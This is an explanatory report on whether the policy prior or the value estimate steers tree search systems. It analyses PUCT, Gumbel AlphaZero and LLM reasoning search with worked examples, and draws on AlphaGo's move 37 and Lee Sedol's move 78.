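# Policy or value estimate: which one steers a tree search system

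## What are the policy, the value estimate and the search, and what does it mean for one of them to steer?

In tree search, a program builds a branching record of possible futures, scores the points it reaches, and uses those scores to pick its next action. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, combined tree search with two parts trained from data, and many later systems do the same. One part, the policy, gives each possible next action a probability. The other, the value estimate, predicts how well things will turn out from a given position or partial answer. Researchers now run similar searches over the reasoning steps of large language models, using the language model in place of the policy and a checker or scoring model in place of the value estimate.

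*Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning* (2023) examined AlphaZero, a descendant of AlphaGo that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing itself, and reported that its policy and value predictions contradict each other in many positions. In those positions, how the search combines the two predictions determines which one the chosen move reflects more.

### One simulation on a Go board

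In Go, players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. A typical position offers about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, so the full tree has about 250^150 lines of play, far too many for any computer to search. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how AlphaGo reduced the tree. The policy narrows it by concentrating the search on a few of the 250 moves, and the value estimate shortens it by scoring a position some way ahead, without playing the game to its end.

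The search is Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which grows the tree one simulation at a time. Suppose Black is to move and has 250 legal moves. For each move, the program stores a prior, which is the policy's probability for the move before the search has evaluated it. It also stores a visit count, which is the number of simulations that have passed through the move, and the average score from those simulations. Each simulation has four phases: selection, expansion, evaluation and backup.

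In selection, the program starts at the current position and takes the move with the highest total of average score and bonus. The bonus, under a rule called PUCT, is proportional to the prior and shrinks as visits pile up. The program then does the same for White's reply, and for Black's answer to that, until it comes to the edge of the tree it has built so far. Expansion adds a new position at that edge. The policy network processes the position once, and its probabilities become the priors of the moves leading out of it. (AlphaGo held this step back until a move had collected roughly 40 visits, so that the slow networks could keep up.)

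Evaluation gives the position at the edge of the tree a score. In AlphaGo, half of the score came from the value network and half from the result of a rollout, in which a fast and much cruder policy played the game to the end. Backup then updates every move on the path from the starting position to the scored one, adding one to the move's visit count and including the new score in its average.

When its search time runs out, AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits. Silver and colleagues chose the visit count over the average score because it is less sensitive to outliers. A move visited only three times can have a high average by luck. If the most visited move and the move with the highest average differed, the match version kept searching.

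The visit count that decides the move therefore depends on both the policy and the value estimate. A move can collect visits because its prior was high or because its scores were good, and it is impossible to tell which from the final count alone.

### What each part learned from

AlphaGo learned its prior from human games. Its designers took 29.4 million positions from 160,000 games played by people ranked 6 to 9 dan on KGS, an online Go server, and trained a network to raise the probability of the move the human had made. The network's top choice matched the human's in 57.0% of positions held out from training. The designers then improved a copy of the network by reinforcement learning, playing it against earlier versions of itself with a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The search still used the original network for its priors because it worked better there than the improved copy.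 Silver and colleagues presume this is because people consider a varied set of promising moves, while reinforcement learning settles on a single best one.

The value network learned from game results. Training it on complete human games failed because successive positions in a game differ by one stone and share the same outcome, so the network memorised games. Its error was 0.19 on positions it had trained on and 0.37 on new ones. The designers instead generated 30 million positions, each from a separate game, and had the improved policy play both sides to the finish. With that data, the error was nearly equal on training positions (0.226) and new ones (0.234).

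So the prior approximates what a strong human player would do, and the value network approximates who would win if the improved policy took over both colours. This complicates crediting the two parts separately, because a value estimate of this kind always assumes some policy. Even if the prior is removed from the search, the value network's estimates still depend on how the improved policy plays.

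Later versions tied the parts closer together. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) reports that the version that beat Lee Sedol had a value network trained on fast games AlphaGo had played against itself, whereas the earlier version's value network had learned from games between policy networks playing without search. The paper also introduced AlphaGo Zero, which used no human games or rollouts. Its single network output both move probabilities and a value. Training pushed the move probabilities towards the visit counts of the program's own searches, so they partly reflect what the value estimate favoured in earlier rounds.

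### The same roles in a language model

These terms carry over fairly directly to language models. *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Efficient LLM Tree Search* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) defines them in the form most papers use. The position is the question plus the reasoning steps written so far. An action appends the next step, which may be a line of text or a fixed number of tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes). The language model supplies the probabilities of next steps. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines the value of an unfinished chain of reasoning as the probability of reaching a correct answer from there. One can estimate this value by letting the model finish the chain many times and taking the share of correct endings.

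Because the parts now vary so much, this report names them by their jobs. The proposer supplies candidate actions. In Go it is a policy network, and in reasoning search it is a language model. The evaluator scores those actions, and it can be a value network, a test suite that runs the model's code, a proof checker, or a reward model trained to grade answers. A process reward model grades each step of the reasoning as well as the end result.

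Three ways of combining proposer and evaluator come up constantly:

- Best-of-N draws N complete answers from the model and keeps the one the evaluator scores highest. The evaluator has no effect until the writing is over.
- Beam search applies the scores along the way. In the version that Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, tested, the model writes N first steps, the program keeps the best N/M of them by process reward, and the model writes M continuations of each survivor. With N = 16 and M = 4, that means sixteen steps, four survivors, and sixteen steps again, until the answers are complete.
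- Tree search, in the MCTS form, keeps statistics on every branch it has opened and can return to one it had neglected.

Unlike MCTS, beam search discards branches permanently. Once it drops the right opening, accurate scoring later cannot recover it, as *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) points out.

Tree search over language differs from tree search over Go in two ways. First, AlphaGo's tree includes every legal move, however small its prior. Nobody can list all possible next sentences, so in the usual language designs a step enters the tree only if the model happens to write it. Second, models repeat themselves. Huang and colleagues ran a beam search with twenty continuations per step on grade-school mathematics problems and compared the continuations that grew from the same point. They compared embeddings, which represent meaning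 numerically, on a scale where 1 means identical direction. Most pairs had a similarity above 0.95, so twenty samples may contain very few ideas.

The evaluator also often depends partly on the policy. Some systems have the language model grade its own steps, and others use the model's confidence, measured as the average log-probability of the text it wrote, as the value. The algorithm that He and colleagues analyse prunes by the model's own likelihood at every step and uses an outside reward model only to choose among the finished answers. Even a separately trained grader can depend on the model. Snell and colleagues trained theirs on the results of letting the base model complete each partial solution, so its scores predict how well that model will do from there. AlphaGo's value network depends in the same way on the policy that played its training games.

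### Two tests of steering

Writers on the subject often say that the evaluator does the steering. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write in their survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search* that the evaluation signal "steers the entire search process". The forum essay *Steering subsystems capabilities agency and alignment* describes the critic, the part of a reinforcement learning system that predicts future reward, as arguably one type of "steering subsystem". This view is appealing because the search is meant to maximise the evaluator's scores.

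But then it is hard to see what the policy is for. This question comes up in *Is AlphaGo actually a consequentialist utility maximizer*, a discussion on the same forum, where someone replied that deciding which moves are worth searching is different from deciding which look most likely to win. Suppose a class of moves usually fails but is occasionally brilliant, and the network can recognise the class but not which of its moves are brilliant. A good policy would direct the search to these moves even though their expected value is poor.

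An earlier survey by much the same team has a formula that separates the two jobs. In the notation of Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning*, a search returns

p* = argmax V(p), taken over p in A(π, Q, C)

where p is a chain of reasoning, V is the evaluator's score, and A(π, Q, C) is the set of chains the search gets to examine on problem Q, given the policy π and a compute budget C. The policy appears only in the set. The evaluator appears only in the thing to maximise.

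This gives the first test, which is to ask which part determines the search's reach and which determines its selection. Reach is the set of actions or answers the search will examine within its budget, and selection is the choice it makes among them. In best-of-N, the model determines the reach for a given N, and the evaluator determines the selection. If the model gives a certain answer with probability p, the chance that N samples include it is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With p = 0.001 and N = 100, that chance is about 9.5%, and the evaluator cannot change it, however highly it scores the answer.

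The division between proposer and evaluator is less clear in a search with many steps. The evaluator's scores at step one determine which branches survive to step two, so they also affect what the search can reach later. The same is true of MCTS, which runs more simulations through branches with good average values and extends the tree there. The proposer still supplies the candidates at each point the search reaches.

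The swap test is more experimental. We replace one part, keep the other part and the budget fixed, and check whether the system behaves differently. If replacing the policy changes the moves but replacing the value estimate does not, the policy steers the system over that range of replacements.

The two tests can disagree, as in the three-move example below. The search examines the most probable moves first, as many as its budget allows, and then plays the one with the highest score.

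| | Move A | Move B | Move C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old policy (probability) | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| New policy (probability) | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Old evaluator (score) | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| New evaluator (score) | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.20 |

With the old policy, the old evaluator and a budget of two moves, the search examines A and B and plays B. Judged by selection, the evaluator steers, because the policy favoured A by a wide margin but the evaluator's scores led the search to choose B. In the swap test, replacing the evaluator changes nothing, and the search still examines A and B and plays B. Replacing the policy instead makes the search examine C and B and play C. Only the change of policy affects the search's behaviour, even though the search rejected the old policy's favourite move.

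| Policy | Evaluator | Move played, budget of two | Move played, budget of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | B | C |
| Old | New | B | B |
| New | Old | C | C |
| New | New | B | B |

Increasing the budget to three reverses the result, even though the policy and evaluator stay the same. The search can now reach every move, so the evaluator alone determines what the system plays, whichever policy is used.

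A weakness of the swap test is that its result depends on the replacement. The new evaluator left the move unchanged at a budget of two because it also scores B above A. An evaluator that scored A above B would have changed the move to A, and the same test would have shown that the evaluator steers too. A claim that one part steers is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the alternatives and the budget. The toy search also excludes some moves entirely, whereas PUCT only delays exploring an improbable Go move.

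When one network produces both the policy and the value estimate, as in AlphaGo Zero, or when a language model grades its own reasoning, there may be no clean way to replace one part without affecting the other. An experimenter can still change one output and leave the other alone, for instance by giving the search equal priors for all moves while keeping the network's values.

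## How does the PUCT rule shift control from prior to value estimate as the search budget grows?

The PUCT score of a move a in position s, which each simulation uses to pick its next move, is

Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √N / (1 + n(a))

Here Q(s,a) is the move's average score, P(s,a) is its prior, n(a) is its visit count, and N is the total number of visits to all moves from that position. Everything after the plus sign is a bonus, which the designers can give more weight by choosing a larger constant c. Silver and colleagues set c to 5 in AlphaGo.

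Each visit to any move raises the total visit count N, so the bonus of a neglected move grows with √N without limit. PUCT therefore delays an improbable move rather than excluding it. For a move that receives a steady share of the visits, the bonus shrinks like 1/√N. As a result, the priors determine where the simulations go early in a search, and the average values take over later.

### The trade-off behind the visit counts

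Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020) explained this shift in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*. They showed that the visit counts approximately solve the problem of maximising value minus a penalty for deviating from the prior.

Frankston and Howard (2026), in *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies*, give a short derivation. Let y(a) be the share of all visits that went to move a, and drop the 1 in the denominator for simplicity. The PUCT score becomes

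Q(a) + λ · P(a) / y(a), with λ = c/√N

Each simulation goes to the highest-scoring move and lowers that move's bonus, so over time the scores draw level. Suppose they have all reached a common value α. Solving for the share gives

y(a) = λ · P(a) / (α − Q(a))

where α is whatever number makes the shares add up to 1. The same shares maximise

Σ y(a) · Q(a) − λ · KL(P, y)

The sum is the average value of a move drawn according to the shares. KL(P, y) is the KL divergence, Σ P(a) · log(P(a)/y(a)), which is zero when the shares equal the priors and grows as they move apart. λ therefore sets how strongly the objective penalizes departing from the prior. Grill and colleagues' exact expression for λ is c√N/(|A| + N), where |A| is the number of legal moves. For large N this is close to c/√N, so running four times as many simulations roughly halves λ.

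The real search adds one visit at a time, so it can only approximate these ideal shares. Grill and colleagues prove that PUCT picks the move whose extra visit raises the objective fastest, and that this move's current share is never above its ideal share. If the ideal shares stayed fixed, no move's actual share would differ from its ideal by more than (|A| − 1)/(|A| + N). With two moves and 1,600 visits, that limit is less than a tenth of a percentage point.

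These proofs require every prior to be above zero. The bound also requires a fixed target, but in a real search the target moves as λ shrinks and the averages change. Q refers to the search's own averages, which may be wrong. A move the search has never tried has no average, so the programmer picks a default score for it, and the ideal shares depend on that default until the move's first visit.

### Two moves, one of them improbable

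Suppose a position has only two moves. The policy gives the favourite a prior of 0.9999 and the other move 0.0001, which is about the probability AlphaGo's policy reportedly gave move 37 against Lee Sedol. Let c = 2, and let the low-prior move's true value be higher by 0.1, which is five percentage points of winning chance on AlphaGo's scale of −1 to +1.

First assume that the search already knows both values. Put the favourite's value at 0 and the rare move's at 0.1. After 400 visits λ is 2/20 = 0.1, and α must satisfy

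0.1 × 0.9999/α + 0.1 × 0.0001/(α − 0.1) = 1

The solution is α = 0.101, which gives the rare move a share of 0.00001/0.001, or 1%. After 1,600 visits, λ is 0.05 and the share is 50%. The share rises to 80% after 10,000 visits and 98% after a million.

Once λ is well below the value gap, the rare move's share of visits is very nearly 1 − λ/gap, which does not depend on the prior. Raising the move's prior a hundredfold, to 0.01, moves the point at which it has half the visits only from 1,600 visits to about 1,540. Halving the value gap to 0.05 moves that point to 6,400. In general, the halfway point is near 4c²/gap², so the value gap and c determine when control passes from the prior to the value estimate.

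But the search does not know the rare move's value until it tries the move, and here the prior matters a great deal. While the favourite takes every visit, its bonus is about 2/√N. The untried move's bonus is 2 × 0.0001 × √N. If the default score of an untried move equals the favourite's average, the first visit comes when the two bonuses cross, at about 10,000 visits. (The constant c cancels out, and the threshold is simply the ratio of the priors.) If the default is 0.1 worse than the favourite, the untried move's bonus must also make up that deficit:

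0.0002√N = 0.1 + 2/√N

This gives about 270,000 visits. If the default value were 0.1 better than the favourite's value, which is the true difference, the search would try the move after about 370 visits.

The table compares the ideal share with what the real search would do, assuming that a single visit reveals each move's true value.

| Total visits | Rare move's ideal share | Actual share, untried moves scored equal to the favourite | Actual share, untried moves scored 0.1 worse |
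|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| 1,600 | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 80% | first visit | 0% |
| 20,000 | 86% | 50% | 0% |
| 1,000,000 | 98% | 98% | 73% |

In the third column, the rare move takes every simulation from its first visit onward, because the favourite is already far above its ideal share. The rare move becomes the most visited at about 20,000 visits, and the search would play it from then on. With the pessimistic default, this happens at about 540,000 visits. If the value gap alone determined the switch, it would have happened at 1,600, so nearly all of the delay comes from the prior and the default score, which determine when the search first tries the move.

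A misleading first evaluation lengthens the delay further. If the first visit returned a score 0.1 below the favourite's, perhaps because the move's merit only appears several moves later, the second visit would not come until about a million simulations. The value estimate must therefore reflect some of the move's merit at a shallow depth, or the search must be large enough to keep returning to it.

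Raising the constant c has two opposing effects. Increasing it from 2 to AlphaGo's 5 moves the ideal halfway point from 1,600 visits to 10,000, which favours the prior. It also brings the first visit under the pessimistic default forward from 270,000 to about 58,000. For a move with a very small prior, the second effect is larger, so the search plays the better move sooner.

These figures are for a single position, and λ depends on the visits to that position. A search with 10,000 simulations at the root may have only a few hundred at a position three moves down, where the prior still largely decides which replies the simulations examine. The averages that reach the root come from those lower positions. Even when the better move at a position is well established, the position's average includes the visits spent on the other move. After 10,000 visits in the idealised example, the average is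 0.08, although the best move is worth 0.1. Sampling from the exact ideal shares during the search improved results even at Grill and colleagues' largest budget, and they suggest this is because positions deep in the tree always have few simulations.

### Design choices that move the balance

In the example, the program played the most visited move. If it instead played the move with the highest average, it would choose the rare move right after that move's first visit, at 10,000 simulations instead of 20,000. This would give the value estimate control earlier but remove the protection against outliers that visit counts provide. AlphaGo's match version searched longer when the two criteria disagreed, so it would have kept searching while the rare move had the better average and the favourite had more visits.

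In self-play training, AlphaZero picks each move at random with probability proportional to n(a)^(1/τ), where n(a) is the move's visit count and τ is a temperature (Lan, Li and colleagues, 2019, *Multiple Policy Value Monte Carlo Tree Search*). If visits are split 80 to 20 between two moves, AlphaZero plays the less visited one one time in five at τ = 1 and about one time in seventeen at τ = 0.5.

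A different temperature can act on the prior before the search starts. Raising each prior to the power 0.67 and rescaling flattens the priors. A prior of 0.0001 becomes about 0.002, and the first visit under the equal default then comes after about 480 simulations. Raising each prior to the power 1.5 sharpens them, which turns 0.0001 into a millionth and delays the first visit to a million simulations. AlphaGo's published settings include a softmax temperature of 0.67. Under the usual convention, the temperature divides the network's raw outputs, so 0.67 sharpens the priors. But the paper writes the temperature as a superscript on the policy, which could also mean that each prior is raised to the power 0.67.

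During training, AlphaZero also adds Dirichlet noise to the priors at the root so that the search does not always visit the most probable moves. If the noise raised the prior of the rare move from 0.0001 to 0.01, the search would try that move after about 100 visits. Danihelka, Guez and colleagues (2022) point out in *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel* that the noise can make a policy worse, even one that was already optimal. Because the noise applies only at the root, it does not help the search find a brilliant reply two moves later.

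The default score for untried moves may matter more than any of these settings, and published descriptions differ on it. In Danihelka and colleagues' account of AlphaZero, values run from 0 to 1 and an untried move scores 0, the worst possible result. If the favourite move averages 0.5, the search then takes more than six million visits to try the rare move in the example. On a scale from −1 to 1, a default of 0 means an even game, so its effect depends on who is winning. The search again takes more than six million visits if the player's favourite move averages +0.5. If the favourite averages −0.5, the default is higher than that average, and the search tries the rare move after 14 visits.

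Grill and colleagues describe a version that gives an untried move the lowest value found in the tree so far and rescales all values so that the lowest in the tree is 0 and the highest is 1. In a tree whose values span only 0.2, a true gap of 0.1 becomes 0.5, and the ideal halfway point drops from 1,600 visits to 64. It is therefore hard to tell from the search budget alone whether the prior or the value estimate is in control, because that also depends on how the program scales its values.

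A move with a prior of exactly zero never gets an exploration bonus. The search will try it only if its default score beats the favourite's full PUCT score, which never happens under a pessimistic default. This exclusion comes entirely from the need to try a move before its value is known. The optimisation problem itself does not exclude the move, because KL(P, y) heavily penalises shares that drop a move with a high prior but barely penalises shares that add a move with a prior at or near zero. In the idealised example, even a rare move with a prior of zero would have half the visits at a budget of 1,600.

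Swapping the two distributions gives the penalty KL(y, P), whose solution makes each move's share proportional to P(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ). If a move's prior is zero, its share stays at zero whatever its value. A small prior also delays the shift to the value estimate for longer. With the same λ = 2/√N and both values known, the rare move would reach half the visits at about N = 34,000, compared with 1,600 under PUCT. With a prior of 0.01, it would do so at about 8,400. The prior's weak effect on when control passes is therefore specific to PUCT's form of the penalty. Under the swapped penalty, which also appears in work on human-like play, the prior affects both when control passes and which moves the value estimate can promote.

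### Gumbel AlphaZero and very small budgets

A program with two simulations and 362 possible moves, as on a full Go board with the option to pass, has far too few simulations for PUCT's shares to approach their ideals. Danihelka and colleagues give a three-move example in which adding such a small search to the policy makes play worse. The priors are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the true values are 0, 0 and 1. Sampling a move from the policy earns 0.2 on average. A search that examines the two most probable moves and plays the better one earns 0, because it never examines the third.

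Their replacement, Gumbel AlphaZero, samples its candidate moves from the policy. It adds an independent random number from the Gumbel distribution to the logarithm of each move's prior. The move with the highest total is an exact random sample from the policy, and the moves with the top m totals are m samples without repeats. After evaluating these candidates, the program plays the one with the highest sum of random number, log prior and scaled value.

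The method is safe because it keeps the same random numbers for the final choice. The candidates always include the move that plain sampling from the policy would have played. Another candidate can displace it only by having a higher value, so if the values are correct, the result is on average at least as good as the policy alone. In the three-move example, two draws without repeats include the valuable third move about 49% of the time, and the expected result rises from 0.2 to about 0.49.

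When there are more simulations than candidates, the program uses sequential halving. For example, with 200 simulations and 16 candidates, it runs four rounds of about 50 simulations each and drops the worse half of the candidates after every round. Each candidate gets about three visits in the first round, and the last two get 25 each in the final round. Danihelka and colleagues prefer this to PUCT at the root because the algorithms PUCT derives from were designed to limit total losses across all trials, while only the final choice matters at the root.

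In this scheme, the value estimate soon outweighs the prior in choosing among the candidate moves. At the standard settings, the value is multiplied by 50 plus the visit count of the most visited move. Ignoring the random numbers, a value gap of 0.1 outweighs prior odds of 10,000 to 1 once that move has about 43 visits. However, the prior restricts the choice of moves to search more strictly than it does under PUCT. In Go, the program draws at most 16 candidates, mostly according to the prior but partly by chance, and a move outside them gets no simulations at the root for that decision, however large the budget.

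Gumbel AlphaZero also changes the default value for untried moves when it trains its policy. It assigns each one an estimate of the policy's average value, so the default neither favors nor penalizes the move. *MiniZero* (Wu, Guei and colleagues, 2023) explains that visit counts are unusable as a training target when the search samples so few moves.

Danihelka and colleagues tested the design on MuZero, a relative of AlphaZero that learns its own model of the game's rules. On a 9 by 9 Go board, ordinary MuZero failed to learn when it trained with 16 or fewer simulations per move, while the Gumbel version learned with two. With 400 simulations on the full board, the Gumbel version matched or exceeded the original, so the changes matter mainly when there are few simulations.

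Giving the value estimate control sooner did not always improve performance. On the Atari game Beam Rider, where the program sees only part of the game's state, performance fell when the experimenters made the value multiplier very large, because the prior contained useful information that the value estimates lacked. *Iterative Gumbel Planning for Continuous Control* (2026) also lists reliable value estimates among the conditions for a Gumbel search to improve on its prior. That paper covers continuous actions, such as the settings of a robot's motors, where a program can sample only a small set of candidates and any action it doesn't sample effectively has a prior of zero.

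### Rules from 2025 and 2026

Weichart (2025) observes in *Variance-Aware Prior-Based Tree Policies for Monte Carlo Tree Search* that PUCT's designers found its form by experiment. The older rule UCB1, which has no prior, uses a bonus of √(log N/(1 + n(a))) that is supported by a proof. PUCT replaced this with √N/(1 + n(a)), and nobody had a systematic way to add priors to other rules. Weichart developed one by reversing Grill and colleagues' argument. This involves writing the bonus of a rule without priors as the slope of a penalty, extending that penalty to measure distance from a prior, and deriving the new bonus from the extended penalty.

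Applying the method to UCB1 gives a bonus of c · √(P(a) · log N/(1 + n(a))). In the two-move example with c = 2, this rule would first try the rare move at the same 10,000 visits under the equal default. Under the default that is 0.1 worse, it would need more than 70 billion visits, because √(log N) grows very slowly. PUCT's √N is unproven, but it grows fast enough to make trying an underrated move feasible under a pessimistic default.

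Weichart's main proposal, PUCT-V, multiplies most of the bonus by the standard deviation of the scores seen below the move, and adds a smaller term that does not depend on it. The more those scores vary, the larger the move's prior-driven bonus is and the longer the prior keeps its influence before the averages take over. In tests with two slot machines and 400,000 pulls, PUCT-V lost less than PUCT to wrong choices in all three settings, both with an uninformative prior and with one that put 0.8 on the better machine. On MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games, it trained better policies than PUCT on Asterix and Seaquest, and similar ones on the games without randomness.

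Frankston and Howard use the ideal shares directly, at every position in the tree. Their program first allocates all simulations according to the priors, then works back from the ends of the tree, computing λ · P(a)/(α − Q(a)) at each position. The evaluator's estimates therefore cannot redirect simulations towards promising moves. With a budget of 1,600, the rare move in the running example has about a 16% chance of getting one simulation. If it gets one and the evaluation is accurate, the formula immediately gives it roughly half the probability. If it gets none, its probability is zero. Fixing the tree in advance lets the hardware evaluate positions in large batches. On the board game Othello, a search of 1,024 simulations from one position took 8.9 milliseconds, against 390 milliseconds with the usual method. Networks trained this way still matched the quality of conventionally trained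 ones in about a third of the time.

In *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement*, Oren, Vadocz and colleagues (2026) let the balance between prior and value estimate vary from move to move. Gumbel AlphaZero scales all values at a position by the visit count of its most visited move, so a value based on one simulation gets the same weight as one based on a hundred. Oren and colleagues derive a rule that shrinks each move's estimated advantage according to its own uncertainty, which they assume falls in proportion to the move's visits. A move's probability therefore stays close to its prior after few visits and depends more on its value estimate as visits accumulate. The derivation assumes that evaluation errors are unbiased, so the rule does not protect against an evaluator that consistently errs in one direction.

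On 9 by 9 Go, averaged over five training runs, the new rule was about 108 Elo points stronger than Gumbel AlphaZero, which corresponds to winning about 65% of games. Adding a network output that predicts each move's value separately, including moves the search has not tried, increased the lead to 277 points, or about 83% of games. The same output made the original Gumbel AlphaZero weaker. With the networks held fixed, the new rule with this output was the strongest of all the PUCT and Gumbel variants tested, at every search budget, in both 9 by 9 Go and chess.

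## What do AlphaGo's move 37 and Lee Sedol's move 78 show about what guided the search?

AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol four games to one in Seoul between 9 and 15 March 2016. AlphaGo's move 37 in game 2 and Lee's move 78 in game 4, the only game he won, have become stock examples of what a search can find and can miss. In a post after the match, Google put the chance of a human playing each move at 1 in 10,000.

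### Move 37

AlphaGo played Black in game 2. At move 36, Lee placed a stone on the fourth line from the right-hand edge, and AlphaGo answered with move 37, a shoulder hit on the fifth line at P10. A shoulder hit is a stone placed diagonally above an opponent's stone, on the side facing the centre, to press it towards the edge. Players normally use it against stones on the third line, because pressing down a fourth-line stone gives the opponent a lot of territory along the side. Michael Redmond, a 9-dan professional commenting in English, put the stone on his demonstration board and then moved it, assuming someone had entered the wrong point. Lee thought for about 15 minutes before replying, and resigned after 211 moves.

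The 1 in 10,000 figure is the prior probability of move 37, though people often repeat it as AlphaGo's final evaluation of the move. In the published version of AlphaGo, the prior came from the games of strong amateurs, so the figure doesn't measure how likely a top professional was to find the move either. Despite the low prior, move 37, at P10, must have been at or near the top of the visit count by the time AlphaGo played it.

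The usual reading is therefore that a high value estimate outweighed move 37's low prior. Bailey (2017), in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, argues that the move "must have had a very high action value" to overcome so low a prior, and that this value must have come from the value network, which had learned from self-play. Chris Maddison, one of AlphaGo's authors, gave a similar account in a University of Toronto interview, *Behind the scenes at Google DeepMind Challenge Match*. He said that the search starts with human-like preferences, but that AlphaGo "can overwhelm that bias" when it finds moves with better outcomes. Maddison was explaining the general mechanism and gave no search figures for move 37.

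If the search actually used 1 in 10,000 as the prior, part of this reading follows almost directly from arithmetic, because P10 needed a higher average score to overtake the moves with large priors. The score need not have been much higher, though. In the two-move example of the last section, with AlphaGo's exploration constant of 5, an advantage of half a percentage point in winning chance gives the improbable move half the visits after about a million simulations. DeepMind quoted a speed of 60,000 positions a second for AlphaGo, which would be 3.6 million a minute. Bailey also wonders whether the search might never have sampled the move. At that speed, the search probably would have visited it at least once under most of the default scores that programs give untried moves.

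Other programmers tried to reproduce the choice. The most detailed attempt is in a mailing-list discussion that Yamashita (2017) opened with *mini-max with Policy and Value network*. Gian-Carlo Pascutto, who wrote the Go program Leela, ran the position through his own policy network, also trained on human games. It gave P10 a probability of about 0.0012%, or 1 in 84,000. Its first choice, E13, got 30%, and some 60 other moves came in between. Two networks of the same kind therefore disagreed about the move by a factor of eight, which is a reason not to lean on the exact figure. (P10 still ranked above most of the 325 legal moves.)

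Pascutto then let Leela search:

| Move | Prior | Visits | Win rate | Value network evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D6 | 6.3% | 1,359,934 | 53.21% | 38,918 |
| P10 | 0.0% (rounded) | 421 | 52.68% | 8 |

The two win rates are half a point apart, but the visits differ by a factor of more than 3,000. Leela would have played D6. Its value network had evaluated only eight positions below P10, so its estimate of that move rested on very little evidence. A move with a low prior gets few visits, so the search gathers little of the evidence that could correct the prior. Pascutto thought AlphaGo might have chosen P10 because it had enough computing power to outweigh a low prior, or because it had a larger policy network that rated the move higher than his did.

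Ingo Althöfer replied that in the summer of 2016 he had repeatedly run the match positions through another program, the deep-learning version of Crazy Stone, and that it chose P10 in 3 of 20 runs. It did so only when the search switched to P10 rather early and then stayed with it. As far as another participant knew, that version of Crazy Stone had no value network and scored positions by rollouts alone. If so, Bailey's inference is too strong, because a program could choose P10 without a network that had learned the move's value from self-play.

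### What a newer prior makes of the move

KataGo is an open-source Go program that learned by playing itself and is stronger than the AlphaGo of 2016. Its main developer has reported that, before any search, the policy of a recent KataGo network gives move 37 a probability of about 25%, roughly 2,500 times the figure DeepMind gave. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019), a review of the game with KataGo, found that KataGo would have played one other exchange first and then the same move.

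The usual reading can still be right. KataGo's policy, like AlphaGo Zero's, is trained towards the results of the program's own searches, so its prior reflects years of value estimates. A later network can therefore immediately propose a move that AlphaGo's search had to find despite a low prior in 2016.

The developer's remarks about what kind of move it was matter more here. There are no critical tactics around P10. The plausible continuations and the shapes they lead to are fairly obvious, and the hard part is judging whether those shapes will be good over the next 50 to 100 moves. Neither a person nor a program can calculate that far, so the developer thinks a network finds the move by intuition rather than deep search. If the value estimate did override the prior in game 2, it probably did so because it rated positions a few moves ahead highly. This contradicts the popular account, in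 which the machine calculated its way to a move that intuition could not reach.

The developer also says that both players had other options that were about equally good, that the evaluation hardly changes over the move and the next two or three, and that Lee's reply was fine. *Stonefight at the Goke Corral*, an essay on the match, draws on human commentary to argue that P10 "did not win the game" and that Lee was ahead for several stretches afterwards, though AlphaGo's own evaluation reportedly showed a steady advantage. When several moves are nearly equal, a small change in the prior, the value estimate or the order of the early simulations can decide which one the program plays, so three runs in twenty is about what one would expect. The move is therefore decent evidence that a value estimate can outweigh a prior, but it does little to show that this affected the result.

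People who call move 37 a move no policy would propose can only be describing a gap between one policy and one evaluator in 2016. That policy imitated human players and gave the move a very low probability. The probability was still above zero, which is all PUCT needs to reach a move eventually. KataGo's learned policy does suggest the move, with a probability of one in four.

### Move 78

In game 4 Lee had White and was behind. AlphaGo had built a large area of influence across the top and centre, and Lee needed a move that would work inside it. Lee's move 78 was a wedge at L11, between black stones at K11 and M11. Gu Li, a 9-dan professional, called the move divine and said he had not foreseen it. AlphaGo replied at K10. It resigned after move 180.

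On the usual account, a low prior kept AlphaGo's search from examining Lee's wedge at move 78 closely, though the search had overcome a low prior to choose move 37. The policy trained on human games also supplies the priors for the opponent's moves, and a reply with a prior of 1 in 10,000 gets few simulations. AlphaGo would therefore have chosen its preceding moves with little analysis of how the wedge could affect them.

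An unexpected move also leaves the program with less earlier analysis to reuse. Programs of this type can keep the part of the tree below the move the opponent plays, so they have already done much of the analysis of a reply they expected. A participant in the forum thread *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo*, which contains Solomon's posts, suggested that AlphaGo had almost no such analysis of the wedge. Another pointed to a chart of the time used, in which AlphaGo took its usual minute or so to answer. If both are right, AlphaGo would have examined the position after move 78 less thoroughly than almost any other in the game.

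But the wedge's own prior explains only part of what happened. Once Lee had played the wedge, its prior no longer mattered, because the search now started from the position with the stone in place. The choice of move 79 depended on the priors and value estimates of Black's replies. Solomon, an amateur 5-dan, argued that the right reply was L10, which threatens to capture the wedging stone from below. An Younggil, an 8-dan professional, said he had not seen L10 while watching the game, so a policy trained on human moves may also have rated it low, but we do not know what prior AlphaGo's network gave it.

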